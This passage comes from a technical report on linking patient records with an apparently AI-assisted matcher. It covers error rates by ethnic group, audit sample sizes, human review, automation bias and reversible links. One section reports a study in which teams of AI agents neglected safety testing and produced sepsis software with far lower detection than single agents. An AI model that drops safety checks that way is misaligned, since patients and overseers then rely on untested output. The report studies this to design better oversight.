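Linkage errors can even reverse a finding. Randall and colleagues cite a study in which HIV-positive men seemed to go into hospital at 0.46 times the rate of the general population. After the researchers improved the linkage, the figure was 1.45.

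### When the gap disappears or reverses

Minority patients have lower linkage rates in some studies but not all. *Data Linkage* (Bohensky, Jolley and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 33 studies that compared linked with unlinked records. Of the 14 that looked at ethnic or racial groups, seven found lower linkage rates for minorities, five found no difference, and one had results that depended on the linkage method. The last found lower rates for Australian-born mothers, who more often used private hospitals that didn't record their full names.

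The results for sex were just as mixed. Five of ten studies found no difference, three found lower rates for men and two found lower rates for women. Poorer people had lower rates in nine of 11 studies, but the researchers attributed much of this to people refusing consent.

Comparing linked with unlinked records can't reveal false matches or show whether an unlinked record is a missed match or simply has no matching record. Refusals add to these known weaknesses.

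Randall and colleagues avoided these problems by looking for duplicates in four Australian health datasets of 0.8 million to 19.9 million records each. They compared their results with links that official linkage units had already made and checked. Precision was at least 98.6% and recall at least 97.1% in every dataset, but both were about one percentage point lower for people born from 1980 onwards than for those born before 1950.

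Recall was lower for people in remote areas in three of the datasets. In Western Australian hospitals, the matcher missed 10.4% of true matches for people in remote areas and 3.7% for people in major cities. About 5.6% of the links for people in remote areas were false, compared with 0.2% in major cities. The data didn't include ethnicity, but 28% of people in remote areas are Indigenous, compared with 1% in major cities.

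Poorer people's records were harder to link in Western Australia, but richer people's records were harder to link in New South Wales, probably because private hospitals in New South Wales supplied no names. An agency therefore can't assume that the groups with the most errors elsewhere will also have the most in its own registers.

Jewell and colleagues studied 265,300 mental health patients in London. The national health data service matched 93.7% of them to its records. The unmatched share was 5.3% for White patients, 6.7% for Black and Asian patients and 7.5% for those in other ethnic groups. These figures include people who had opted out, so they overstate the missed matches. None of the 5,755 patients without an NHS number had a match. The missing records had little effect on estimates of who was most likely to die, although the link between schizophrenia and death was no longer statistically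 significant.

Downs, Setakis and colleagues (2017), in *Linking strategies and biases when matching cohorts to the National Pupil Database*, compared two groups of children whose records they tried to link to school data. In a national birth cohort whose parents had to opt in, the odds of having no link were three times as high for Black Caribbean children as for White children. Young mental health patients in south London, who were included unless they opted out, showed no such difference. In both groups, Asian, Black African and Mixed children were less likely to be linked than White children.

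### Which error rates to compare

*Through the Fairness Lens* (Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 matchers on eight datasets with 11 measures of fairness. Comparing recall and precision between groups revealed the most gaps. Comparing accuracy and the false positive rate (the share of non-matching pairs accepted as matches) revealed fewer, because obvious non-matches dominate both measures, as they do specificity.

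Suppose the agent makes 95,000 correct links in each of two groups of 100,000 people, plus 1,000 false links in one group and 5,000 in the other. The false positive rates are 0.00001% and 0.00005%, but precision is 99% and 95%.

The limit for an acceptable gap also needs to be chosen carefully. Shahbazi and colleagues tolerated a disparity of 20%, a rule of thumb from American employment law. If overall recall is 96%, a group with 77% recall would pass, even though the agent would miss 23% of its matches.

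A pair of records can belong to two groups at once. If the agent wrongly links a Black patient's record to a White patient's, the error affects both. Shahbazi and colleagues describe two ways to count such pairs. Single fairness counts a pair towards a group if either record belongs to that group, while pairwise fairness counts each combination of groups, such as Black with White, separately.

A group's measured precision can depend on which pairs are counted. Suppose a small group has 9,000 correct links, 20 false links between its own members, and 80 false links to people outside it. Precision is 98.9% if staff count every pair with at least one member, but 99.8% if they count only pairs with two members, which leaves out most of the patients whose records are wrong. Staff should count a pair if either record belongs to the group, and also list the false links between groups.

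Randall and colleagues counted a pair as remote if either address was remote, so people who moved between remote areas and the city counted in both categories. Their records are hard to link because the addresses differ, and they probably make up a larger share of the small remote group than of the city group. This could explain part of the remote group's low recall.

### Fair at one threshold, unfair at another

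A matcher's error rates can be similar for two groups at one threshold and very different at another. Moslemi and Milani (2024), in *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration*, tested matchers on product listings, with Microsoft products as the smaller group. One matcher's recall differed between the groups by 33 percentage points at a threshold of 0.5 and by 11 at 0.9. For another matcher, the gap grew from 17 points to 21 between the same thresholds.

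In *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration* (2024), the same two researchers propose measuring the gap at every threshold t from 0 to 1 and taking the average:

score bias = ∫₀¹ |recall of group A at t − recall of group B at t| dt

They also show why comparing AUC, which measures how well scores separate true matches from lookalikes, isn't enough. On a set of publications, AUC was 93.3% for papers with a female author and 93.9% for the others, although recall differed noticeably at some thresholds. The differences cancelled out in the AUC because each group did better over some ranges of thresholds and worse over others.

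The average is useful for choosing between matchers before anyone has set a threshold. Once the two registers have fixed thresholds, the average includes many others that the agent will never use. Staff should check the gap at the fixed thresholds and at any others they might adopt if the cost ratio changes.

### How many pairs each group needs

To tell a 4% missed-match rate from an 8% one, staff need about 550 true pairs from each group. This gives them an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. The usual approximation is

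n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and 7.84 comes from the chosen 80% and 5%. For rates of 0.04 and 0.08, this is 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0016, or about 549. Staff would expect to find about 22 missed matches in one group and 44 in the other.

Smaller differences need far larger samples. Distinguishing an error rate of 4% from 5% takes about 6,700 true pairs per group, and distinguishing a 0.5% share of false links from 1% takes about 4,700 links per group. With only 100 true pairs per group, staff would miss the difference between 4% and 8% nearly four times in five. Finding no significant difference in a small audit is therefore weak evidence that the groups have equal error rates.

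A simple random sample is an inefficient way to reach these numbers. If a group makes up 2% of the register, staff would have to draw 27,500 records to get 550 from that group. They can draw far fewer records by sampling each group separately, then weighting the results by group size to estimate the overall rate. Staff should also choose the comparisons in advance, because 20 comparisons will produce about one false alarm on average even if no real differences exist.

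### Lowering the threshold for one group

If an audit finds that the agent misses 8% of one group's matches and 4% of everyone else's, the obvious remedy is to lower that group's threshold until the rates are equal. For a group with 10,000 true pairs, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Same threshold as everyone | Lower threshold for this group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed matches | 800 (8%) | 400 (4%) |
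| False matches | 100 | 300 |
| False share of accepted links | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Harm if both errors are equally bad | 900 | 700 |
| Harm if a false match is ten times as bad | 1,800 | 3,400 |

The lower threshold recovers 400 true matches and adds 200 false ones, so it reduces harm only if a false match is less than twice as bad as a missed one. Under the specification, a false match is ten times as bad, so the lower threshold would give the group the same missed-match rate as everyone else but nearly double its harm. When match probabilities are accurate, a threshold based on the relative harm of the two errors minimises expected harm in every group.

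Separate thresholds make more sense when the same score corresponds to different odds of a true match in different groups, but even then they may achieve little. Randall and colleagues found the best threshold for each group in their four datasets, and linkage quality barely changed. Poor data probably caused most of the gap in linkage quality between groups.

Setting different thresholds for different ethnic groups also raises ethical objections. Two patients with identical evidence could get different decisions because of their recorded ethnicity, which may be wrong. If a pair's two records show different ethnic groups, someone has to decide which threshold applies. The group's members also bear the extra false matches, whether or not anyone consulted them.

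Whether separate thresholds are lawful depends on the country and the use. In the United Kingdom, the Equality Act 2010 generally forbids treating people less favourably because of their race, and good intentions are not a defence. If a lower threshold for one racial group causes an extra false match, a patient harmed by it could argue that they were treated less favourably because of their race. A single threshold can also be unlawful if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. American courts are especially strict about government rules that classify people by race. An agency considering separate thresholds needs legal advice before adopting them.

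### Remedies that improve the evidence

Other remedies change the data or the scores. They differ in how they affect the two errors and in whether the agent must know each person's group.

| Remedy | Missed matches | False matches | Does the agent need to know the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better identifiers | Fewer | Fewer | No |
| Weights based on name frequency | Fewer for rare names, more for common ones | Fewer for common names, slightly more for rare ones | No |
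| Wider blocking | Fewer | Slightly more, because the agent compares more strangers | No |
| Score calibration | Depends on the method and data | Depends on the method and data | Yes |
| Lower threshold for one group | Fewer | More | Yes |

Better identifiers are the best remedy because they reduce both kinds of error. The agency can ask hospitals to record NHS numbers and previous names, and keep each name in its original script alongside the English spelling. This takes time, and it doesn't repair old records unless someone goes back to them.

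Weights based on name frequency correct an error in the match score itself. Suppose one surname belongs to one person in 100, another to one in 10,000, and records of the same person agree on surname 90% of the time. Agreement should add 6.5 points to the match weight for the common name and 13.1 for the rare one. Software that uses an average of one in 1,000 adds 9.8 for both. The estimated odds of a match are then ten times too high for strangers who share the common name and ten times too low for people with the rare one. Frequency-based weights apply the same rule to everyone and don't require data on ethnicity.

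The name frequencies should come from the population whose records the agent compares. A surname that is rare nationally may be common in one town, and the agent will often compare people from the same town. Certain first names and surnames also tend to occur together in some communities, so an agent that adds separate weights for them can count the same evidence twice.

Wider blocking is the only remedy in the table that recovers pairs the agent never compared. For the registers, staff could add a blocking pass on birth date and first name, which would recover pairs for many women who had changed their surname, and another that uses lists of equivalent spellings. They should report how many true pairs each pass misses in each group.

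Moslemi and Milani use "score calibration" to mean making the groups' scores more alike, not making match probabilities accurate. For each pair, the software finds its rank within its own group, looks up the score at the same rank in the other group, and averages the two scores, giving more weight to the larger group. In their example, pairs at the same rank score 0.39 in a group of three and 0.31 in a group of six, and both receive a new score of about 0.34.

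This equalises the share of pairs that the agent accepts from each group, even if one group has more true matches. On the product listings, it increased the combined gap in recall and false positive rate for one matcher from 19.5 points to 30.9. A second version separates likely matches from likely non-matches and adjusts each set on its own, which reduced the gap to 7.4 points.

It is too early to use either version on patients. The groups were mostly sets of items such as Microsoft products, printers and beers with "red" in the name, and the only one that concerned people was papers with a female author. Calibration could also interfere with the cost-based threshold. If 0.39 and 0.31 were accurate match probabilities, 0.34 would be wrong for both groups.

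### When the registers don't record the group

Ethnicity is often missing from records, and the gaps aren't random. In the English hospital data for 1998 to 2003, about half the records had no ethnic group, and the missed-match rate for those records was among the highest. Leaving them out of an audit would hide many of the errors, so staff should report "not recorded" as a group of its own.

One option is to infer each person's group from their name. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates a person's race from the racial make-up of their neighbourhood and of people who share their surname. It tends to label minority residents of wealthy neighbourhoods as White. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested language models on voters in Florida and North Carolina who had reported their own race.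 The best model was right 84.7% of the time, against 68.2% for BISG. In a later test that also gave BISG first names, the figures were 83.8% and 78.0%.

Even group labels that are 84% accurate hide much of the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size and have true missed-match rates of 4% and 8%. If 16% of the labels are wrong in each group, the measured rates are 4.6% and 7.4%, and detecting the difference takes about 1,200 true pairs per group, compared with 550 if the labels were correct. If the second group makes up only a tenth of the register, most of the people labelled as members of it belong to the first group, and the measured gap is 1.4 percentage points instead of the true 4.

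Those figures rest on the assumption that labelling and matching errors are unrelated, which is unlikely. If a clerk types Nguyen as Nugent, the agent may miss the match and the name classifier may label that record White. The audit would then assign the error to the wrong group. Language models may also refuse to label some names. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines how such refusals can bias research that relies on the labels.

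It is usually better to ask a sample of consenting patients how they describe themselves. The audit team should keep the answers separate from the agent's data. Staff can also audit by features already in the registers, such as a missing NHS number, a very common surname, several addresses in a few years, a birth date of 1 January or a particular hospital. In the review by Bohensky and colleagues, 13 of 14 studies found that linkage quality varied between places or hospitals, so the hospital is a good feature to check first.

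### Little evidence on language models

Few if any published studies break down a language model's errors in matching people's records by ethnic group. The closest is a study by Shahbazi and colleagues, which tested Ditto, an older matcher built on a small language model. They matched academics in China and Germany by name and country after adding random typing errors to the names. Ditto found 59% of the matches for the Chinese academics and 85% for the German ones. Its precision was 77% for the Chinese academics and 94% for the German ones.

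The gap in recall is cause for concern, but the gap in precision may come from how the researchers prepared the data. They removed 80% of the non-matching pairs that included a German academic, which eliminated most of the chances for a false German match. If those pairs had produced errors at the same rate as the rest, Ditto's precision for German names would have been about 76%, nearly the same as for Chinese names. Several simpler matchers found a higher share of the Chinese matches than of the German ones.

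A second test matched airline passengers to an artificial no-fly list. About 20% of the passengers and 52% of the people on the list were Black. Of Ditto's matches for Black passengers, 31% were false, compared with 22% for White passengers. The simpler matchers made no errors for either group. Both tests used little more than names, so they don't show what happens when birth dates and addresses are available.

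Language models process names unequally. They read text in pieces called tokens, and a tokenizer may keep "Emily" as one token but split "Emilee" into two. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examined how 12 models' tokenizers split first names from Florida's voter roll. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 47% of those associated with White people and 46% of those associated with Asian people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 18% of those associated with Black people. The gap between names associated with White and Black people remained after adjusting for frequency and length. Nobody has shown that this affects record matching.

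Face recognition research gives another reason to check error rates by group. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models that accept images could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Error rates generally differed more by ethnicity than by gender, and in one of the tests all eight models did worst on African faces. These results may not carry over to written records, which are a very different kind of evidence.

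*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* links North Carolina voters who changed address and checks the links against a permanent voter number. The state's voter files also record race, so researchers could run a proper test by comparing both error rates across racial groups.

For the two registers, staff can extend the test of cluster size and wording to each group, using about 550 true matches and 550 lookalikes per group. The lookalikes should come from the same group as the person they resemble, such as two women named Nguyen Thi Lan with similar birth dates, because a stranger with an obviously different name would make the test too easy. Testing six groups would take about 280,000 questions and cost roughly $125 at the price used earlier.

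## Choosing which cases people review, and checking the reviewers

Under the specification, a person reviews doubtful pairs. Reviewers make mistakes and have limited time, which the cost calculations behind the specification did not account for. The agency therefore has to choose carefully which pairs they review, and check their work as well as the agent's.

### How clerical review works

Linkage teams call this work clerical review. A reviewer compares the names, dates and addresses in two records and decides whether the records belong to the same person.

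*Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care* (Coeli, Saraceni and colleagues, 2021) describes linking 1.7 million welfare registrations from Rio de Janeiro to records of primary care, hospital admissions and deaths. Fixed rules and match weights settled most pairs, and eight reviewers judged the rest, each taking a separate batch. After three hours of training, the reviewers had to classify at least 90% of 200 test pairs correctly.

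The reviewers' main instructions depended on how common a name was. If the name was rare, they accepted the pair even when other fields disagreed. If it was common, every other field had to agree. For names in between, the birth date and either the mother's name or the address had to agree. A supervisor decided the pairs that reviewers were unsure about and discussed them with the whole group every week.

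The team reviewed the pairs nearest the threshold, as well as pairs that had passed it if the name was 20 characters or shorter or the second part of the name sounded different. A high score is less trustworthy in such cases, as it is for twins.

Two other reviewers later rechecked random samples of 744 pairs from each group of decisions.

| Welfare register linked to | Share of reviewed pairs accepted | Accepted pairs that were false | Rejected pairs that were true matches |
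|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | About half | 0.40% | 2.96% |
| Hospital admissions | 78.6% | 3.89% | 1.21% |
| Deaths | 16.9% | 2.55% | 0.27% |

At most 1.07% of the links that software had accepted without review were false. Reviewers had the harder pairs, so their higher error rates for hospital admissions and deaths don't mean that software is better at the same task. The true error rates may be higher than those in the table, because the people who rechecked the pairs could see the first decision.

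In *The promise of record linkage for assessing the uptake of health services*, Kabudula, Clark and colleagues (2014) measured how much human review adds to record linkage in rural South Africa. They linked 10,790 clinic patients to a population register of 93,507 people and used fingerprints to establish 623 true matches. Two reviewers independently judged the pairs closest to the match threshold, and a third settled disagreements.

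Reviewing the 5% of pairs just above the threshold and the 5% just below it raised recall from 83.6% to 84.3% and precision from 95.1% to 96.9%. Among the patients with known matches, this added four true matches and removed ten false ones. Each reviewer spent about five hours on 1,131 pairs. Extending the range to 20% on each side took each reviewer 15 hours and added little.

After review, the linkage still missed 98 of the 623 true matches, and match rates did not improve for the groups where they were lowest. The match rate for non-South African patients went from 79% before review to 78% afterwards, while the rate for South Africans went from 90% to 91%.

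Sometimes review isn't worth doing. The Rio team skipped it when linking two primary care databases whose identity numbers came from the same computer system, because a pilot had shown that review took a great deal of work for minimal gain.

### When reviewers disagree, and when they agree on a mistake

In *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, Sorsavanh, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for duplicates among 20,433 child health records in Laos. Three reviewers examined the 5,740 records that shared a birth date, sex and village with another record. They found 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 matching records respectively, and after discussion they agreed on 3,191. At least 218 (6%) of the records the first reviewer had marked as matching were therefore not on the final list.

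The usual measure of agreement between two reviewers is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each accept 95% of pairs. If each chose those pairs at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of all pairs (0.95² + 0.05²), so actual agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more reviewers.

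Assuming all three Lao reviewers marked the 3,191 records on the final list, kappa for the first and third reviewers was between 0.90 and 0.94, which is high. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. The Lao team worked from 21 written rules, one of which accepts a match if the birth date, sex, village and both parents' names agree but the child's name does not. This helps in Laos, where many babies are first registered under a placeholder such as "Eanoi", meaning "baby". But reviewers who follow the rule perfectly will also all merge the records of twin sisters, and kappa will be 1 despite the mistake.

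For this reason, an agency needs to publish more than an agreement score. In *A framework for a consistent and reproducible evaluation of manual review*, Gupta, Kasthurirathne and colleagues (2022) list eight things to report: the data, how staff cleaned them, how staff grouped records for comparison, how they sampled pairs, how reviewers learned and applied the rules, how far reviewers agreed, what software they used, and who the reviewers were. The last item matters because reviewers unfamiliar with a community's names may misjudge them, for example by rejecting a true match because they don't know that Huang and Wong can be the same surname. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing on real data.

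### Which pairs to send to a person

The cost-based review zone works well for choosing pairs if the scores are accurate, but less well for language models that rarely give a middling score. The small model that Kamsteeg and colleagues trained gave nearly every pair a probability close to 0 or 1, even on a set of company records where its F1 was only 0.83. The scores of its right and wrong answers overlapped, so a zone in the middle would miss many errors.

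Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve this. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), nine models predicted the scores that human reviewers would give research papers. When the models had the full text, they nearly always stated a confidence between 0.7 and 1.0, however large their errors.

People can also review the pairs on which two methods disagree, or on which one model changes its answer when asked again. This finds unstable decisions, but as Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF*, comparing repeated answers can't catch errors that a model makes confidently every time.

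Choosing cases by disagreement can also waste reviewers' time. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied which of ten aspects of a research paper a person should judge when an AI system has already scored them all. Asking people about three well-chosen aspects predicted the paper's overall score almost as well as asking about all ten. Choosing the aspects on which people and the AI system disagreed most did substantially worse. An AI score that is always one point too high disagrees with people every time, but a simple correction fixes it. Human judgement adds more where the AI scores fail to reflect differences between papers. The test was retrospective, and a language model had extracted the human judgements from published reviews, but the same reasoning applies to the registers. If the agent always scores double-barrelled surnames too low, staff should correct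 the weight instead of reviewing thousands of such pairs.

The agency can also choose pairs by how much harm a wrong link could do. With the costs used earlier, review is worthwhile when the chance of a false match is above 0.5%. If wrongly carrying over a "do not resuscitate" order would be ten times as harmful, that threshold falls to 0.05% for links that would do so, which raises the upper cut-off from 27.6 to about 30.9. The agent isn't allowed to see medical content, so a separate program would have to flag these charts.

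### Learning from earlier reviews

A cancer study suggests a better way to choose which cases people review. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used a language model to decide whether each change in a patient's drugs began a new line of therapy, or stage of treatment. This task differs from record matching, but it also requires choosing which decisions a person should check.

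Their method groups similar decisions and counts how often clinicians have overturned the model in each group:

estimated chance of error = (decisions overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (decisions checked + 4)

The starting estimate is based on how consistently clinicians decide changes of that kind, and it matters less as reviews accumulate. Clinicians first review the patients whose decisions have the least support, then the software updates the estimates.

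The researchers simulated this with 136 patients for whom clinicians had already classified the treatment. They measured how many patients clinicians would have to review before at most 5% of all patients had an uncorrected error.

| How the next patients are chosen | Patients reviewed to reach 5% | Unreviewed patients with no errors, after 28% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% | 70.1% |
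| Lowest confidence reported by the model | 62.2% | 77.7% |
| Least support from clinicians' past decisions | 44.6% | 85.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% | 93.6% |

The model's own confidence was a poor guide to which cases people should review, because the model rated 96% of its decisions at 8 or more out of 10. Past decisions were a better guide because errors clustered in certain kinds of changes. Changes involving a transplant made up 8.7% of all decisions but 34% of the errors.

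The simulation treated the clinicians' decisions as correct, and roughly a third of patients already had an error, so these percentages won't apply to the registers. A 5% error rate would also be far too high for linking patients' charts. But matching errors cluster too, so the method could work for record matching. Suppose the starting estimate is 1% and reviewers have checked 96 accepted pairs that share a birth date and address but differ in first name. If they overturned 30, the estimated chance of error for the next such pair is 30%, whatever its match weight. If they also checked 96 pairs with the same NHS number and overturned none, the estimate for the next pair of that kind is 0.04%.

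### Why some reviews must be random

All these rules except random selection leave some pairs that nobody will look at. Suppose the agent automatically accepts 900,000 links and 4,500 of them are false. Reviewers who see only the doubtful pairs will find none of the 4,500. Tests by Han and colleagues showed that language models can assign near-certainty to such false links. A random sample of 600 automatic links should contain about three of the false ones, and it can also reveal a kind of error that nobody had thought to look for.

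Staff need to report the error rates for automatic acceptances and rejections separately. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a system that assesses audit risk in company filings. It decided 258 of 310 cases itself and sent the other 52 to people. Five of its own decisions (1.94%) were wrong. All 182 of its negative decisions were right, so the five errors must be among the 76 positive ones, an error rate of about 6.6%. Despite its low overall error rate, the system failed the statistical test its developers had set for certifying it.

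### How many hours review takes

If 2% of a million candidate pairs need review and each takes two minutes, the work takes about 667 hours. One person who reviews for six hours a day would need 111 days, and having two people judge every pair would double the total. The South African reviewers needed only about 16 seconds per pair, and at that rate the work would take about 90 hours. But looking up the old addresses of someone who has moved takes longer. The share that needs review can also be much larger than 2%, as in Laos, where it was 28% of the records.

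Suppose staff have 200 hours to review the 20,000 pairs, half of which are true matches. They can review 6,000 pairs carefully or all of them at 36 seconds each. In the table, careful reviewers are assumed to make no mistakes, while hurried ones are assumed to accept 10% of the false pairs and reject 5% of the true ones.

| What staff do | False matches | Missed matches | Harm at a cost ratio of 10 |
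|---|---|---|---|
| Review 6,000 pairs and leave the rest unlinked | 0 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Review 6,000 pairs and accept the rest | 7,000 | 0 | 70,000 |
| Hurry through all 20,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 10,500 |

Hurrying clears the backlog but does more harm than leaving 14,000 pairs unlinked, though at a cost ratio of 3 it would do less. The second row is by far the worst choice, but an agency under pressure to finish may well choose it, perhaps by raising the agent's authority as a supposedly temporary measure.

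The specification leaves unreviewed pairs unlinked, so staff should start with the most likely matches. Skipping a pair with a 90% chance of being a match is nine times as likely to miss a true match as skipping one with a 10% chance. Even then, the backlog will mostly affect people with incomplete records, because their records make up most of the review zone. Staff should report the backlog for each population group along with the error rates.

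### Approving without checking

Reviewers who have enough time may still accept whatever the software suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this tendency, called automation bias, as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. Its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of mistyped numbers and 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a task rule, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Reviewers of health records may notice a wrong digit in a birth date but forget a rule about twins.

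People who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. When rejecting a figure also meant typing in the right one, people missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. That would still be worse for the registers, where accepting a false match does ten times the harm of rejecting a true one. Everyone saw an AI suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have caught without one.

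People also commonly reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public and people at the United States Military Academy both did this more often than they followed wrong advice. A reviewer who distrusts the agent could separate many records that belong together.

Formal approval can mean even less, since a manager who approves a batch of 20,000 links in an hour spends less than a fifth of a second on each. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Green's 2022 argument that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that human oversight is often invoked without any statement of who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that naming a manager as responsible achieves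 little if that person does not understand the system and cannot change it.

### Using a second agent as the reviewer

An agency short of staff may ask a second AI agent to check the first. The best recent evidence on this comes from software projects. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch nearly every case and keep costs low, but no solution could do both.

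The teams put less weight on safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data or to fix a problem they found. Each agent kept to its own part of the job. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap on this task, but much less on a second task, building a news recommender.

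The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file. The study tested only Claude models, and none of the agents reviewed record pairs. But a similar failure could easily occur in record matching if one agent blocks records, another scores pairs and a third reviews pairs one at a time, but none looks at the finished clusters.

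If the agency does use a second agent, it should check whole clusters and be assigned in writing to find false matches. It shouldn't be able to change any file, because that would remove the limits on what agents can do to the registers. It should be able to pause the run and send pairs to people, but not to clear a pair that would otherwise go to a person. If it made a mistake, it might then waste reviewers' time, but it couldn't approve a false match.

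### Keeping reviewers alert

Reviewers should decide before they see the agent's verdict. The screen shows both records and the address history, and the reviewer chooses "same person", "different people" or "not sure". Each answer should take the same effort, since extra work discourages people from rejecting. The agent's verdict appears after the reviewer answers, and the reviewer may then change the answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 experiment in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI, although people preferred designs that didn't require it.

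Reviewers could also make a first decision before they see the agent's explanation. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make the answer easy to verify. "Both records show 14 Mill Lane in 2019" is therefore more useful than a paragraph on why the two women are probably the same person.

Staff should mix known matches and non-matches into the review queue without telling reviewers which pairs these are. Adding 400 known pairs to a queue of 20,000 takes about 13 more hours. These pairs should include false matches that the agent scored highly, such as twins, and fathers and sons with the same name. A reviewer who rejects all of 60 such false matches probably accepts fewer than 5% of false matches of this kind. Staff can also use the known pairs to directly measure automation bias, which *Stuck on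 Suggestions* (2026) describes as abandoning a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice.

The agency also needs to track how often each reviewer overrules the agent, and whether the reviewer is changing matches to non-matches or the reverse. If overrides fall from 10% to 1%, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Staff can tell which by checking the reviewers' answers on the known pairs. A second person should independently judge a sample of each reviewer's pairs, so that staff can calculate kappa and discuss the disagreements.

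Finally, reviewers need the authority to stop the run and a written rule for when to do so. For example, they could stop it if a random sample of 600 automatic links contains eight or more false ones. If the true share of false links were at the 0.5% ceiling, a sample would contain that many only about 1% of the time. The links remain proposals until staff release them, so a mistaken stop delays the agency by a few days.

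## Making merges reversible and giving people a way to correct them

Even careful reviewers will approve some false matches, so the agency has to be able to undo them. How hard that is depends mostly on whether it linked the records or merged them.

Suppose Ella's record lacks a first name and an NHS number, and a reviewer mistakes it for a second record of her twin sister Emma. If the agency only links the two records, both still exist, and staff can remove the link once someone notices the error.

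A merge is much harder to undo, partly because it overwrites source values. If the merged record keeps Emma's phone number and doctor, Ella's are gone. New entries also go into the shared record after the merge, such as a blood test in March and a prescription in May, and by July nobody may know which twin they belong to. Restoring a backup from February would recover Ella's old details but delete both entries. Other systems also copy the merged record. If staff correct the register but not the pharmacy's copy, the pharmacy's next update may bring the error back.

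If the agency merged the 10,000 false matches from the earlier example, and each merged record gained five entries before anyone noticed, staff would have to decide which of two people each of the 50,000 new entries belonged to.

Removing a false link isn't always enough to separate two records. If a third record has links to both twins, Emma's and Ella's records stay in the same cluster after staff remove the link between them. The next run will also recreate that link, because the fields still agree and the weight is still 29.5. So staff need to store an instruction that the two records belong to different people, and the software has to apply it to whole clusters. Staff also need to act quickly, because one false merge makes another more likely.

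### Building links that staff can undo

The safest design leaves the original records unchanged. The software assembles a combined chart from the linked records whenever a doctor opens it, and each new entry includes the identity details that staff checked at the time, such as an NHS number or a wristband. If staff later split a cluster, the software can use those details to return many entries to the right record, and people only have to sort out the rest. If a hospital's system can hold only one chart per patient, the agency should save complete copies of both charts before merging them.

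Each link also needs a record of its own. For the twins, it might look like this:

| Stored with the link | Example |
|---|---|
| Records | A-20417 (Emma) and B-88106 (no first name) |
| Evidence | Birth date, sex and postcode agree; B-88106 has no NHS number |
| Score | Match weight 29.5 |
| Versions | Instruction page 7, field weights 3, matching program 2.4, no language model |
| Reason for review | Birth date and address agree, but one first name is missing |
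| Decision | Reviewer 12 chose "same person" on 3 March |
| Release | Batch 18, on 9 March |
| Recipients | Two hospitals and a pharmacy system |
| Current state | Withdrawn on 20 July; different people |

If version 3 of the field weights turns out to score missing NHS numbers wrongly, staff can use the version numbers to list every link that relied on those weights. They should mark a bad link as withdrawn rather than delete it, because a doctor may have acted on it and someone may later need to know why it existed.

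Under the specification, the agent can only propose links. Before staff release a batch, the software should report what would change, including the number of links and the size of the largest cluster. If most people in the register have one or two records, a cluster of 40 probably means that chaining has linked records belonging to different people.

Staff can then approve the batch based on a random sample of its links. The 0.5% ceiling requires checking at least 598 links per batch. Smaller batches are easier to withdraw but require more checking overall. Releasing 950,000 links in 19 batches of 50,000 would take 11,362 checks, or about 380 hours at two minutes each. The agency could reasonably start with small batches and make them larger if the first few go well.

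Staff should also test the undo process before they need it. In a copy of the registers, they can join 200 pairs of records that belong to different people, add new entries, send the results to test copies of the other systems, and reverse everything. They should count the values that did not come back, the entries they could not assign, and the systems that still show the old link. Checking only that the link has disappeared would miss these problems.

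Finally, someone has to pass corrections on. When the agency withdraws a link, each organisation that received it should get a notice and confirm that it has corrected its own copy. Researchers need a list of withdrawn links so that they can rerun their analyses.

### Approvals that software can check

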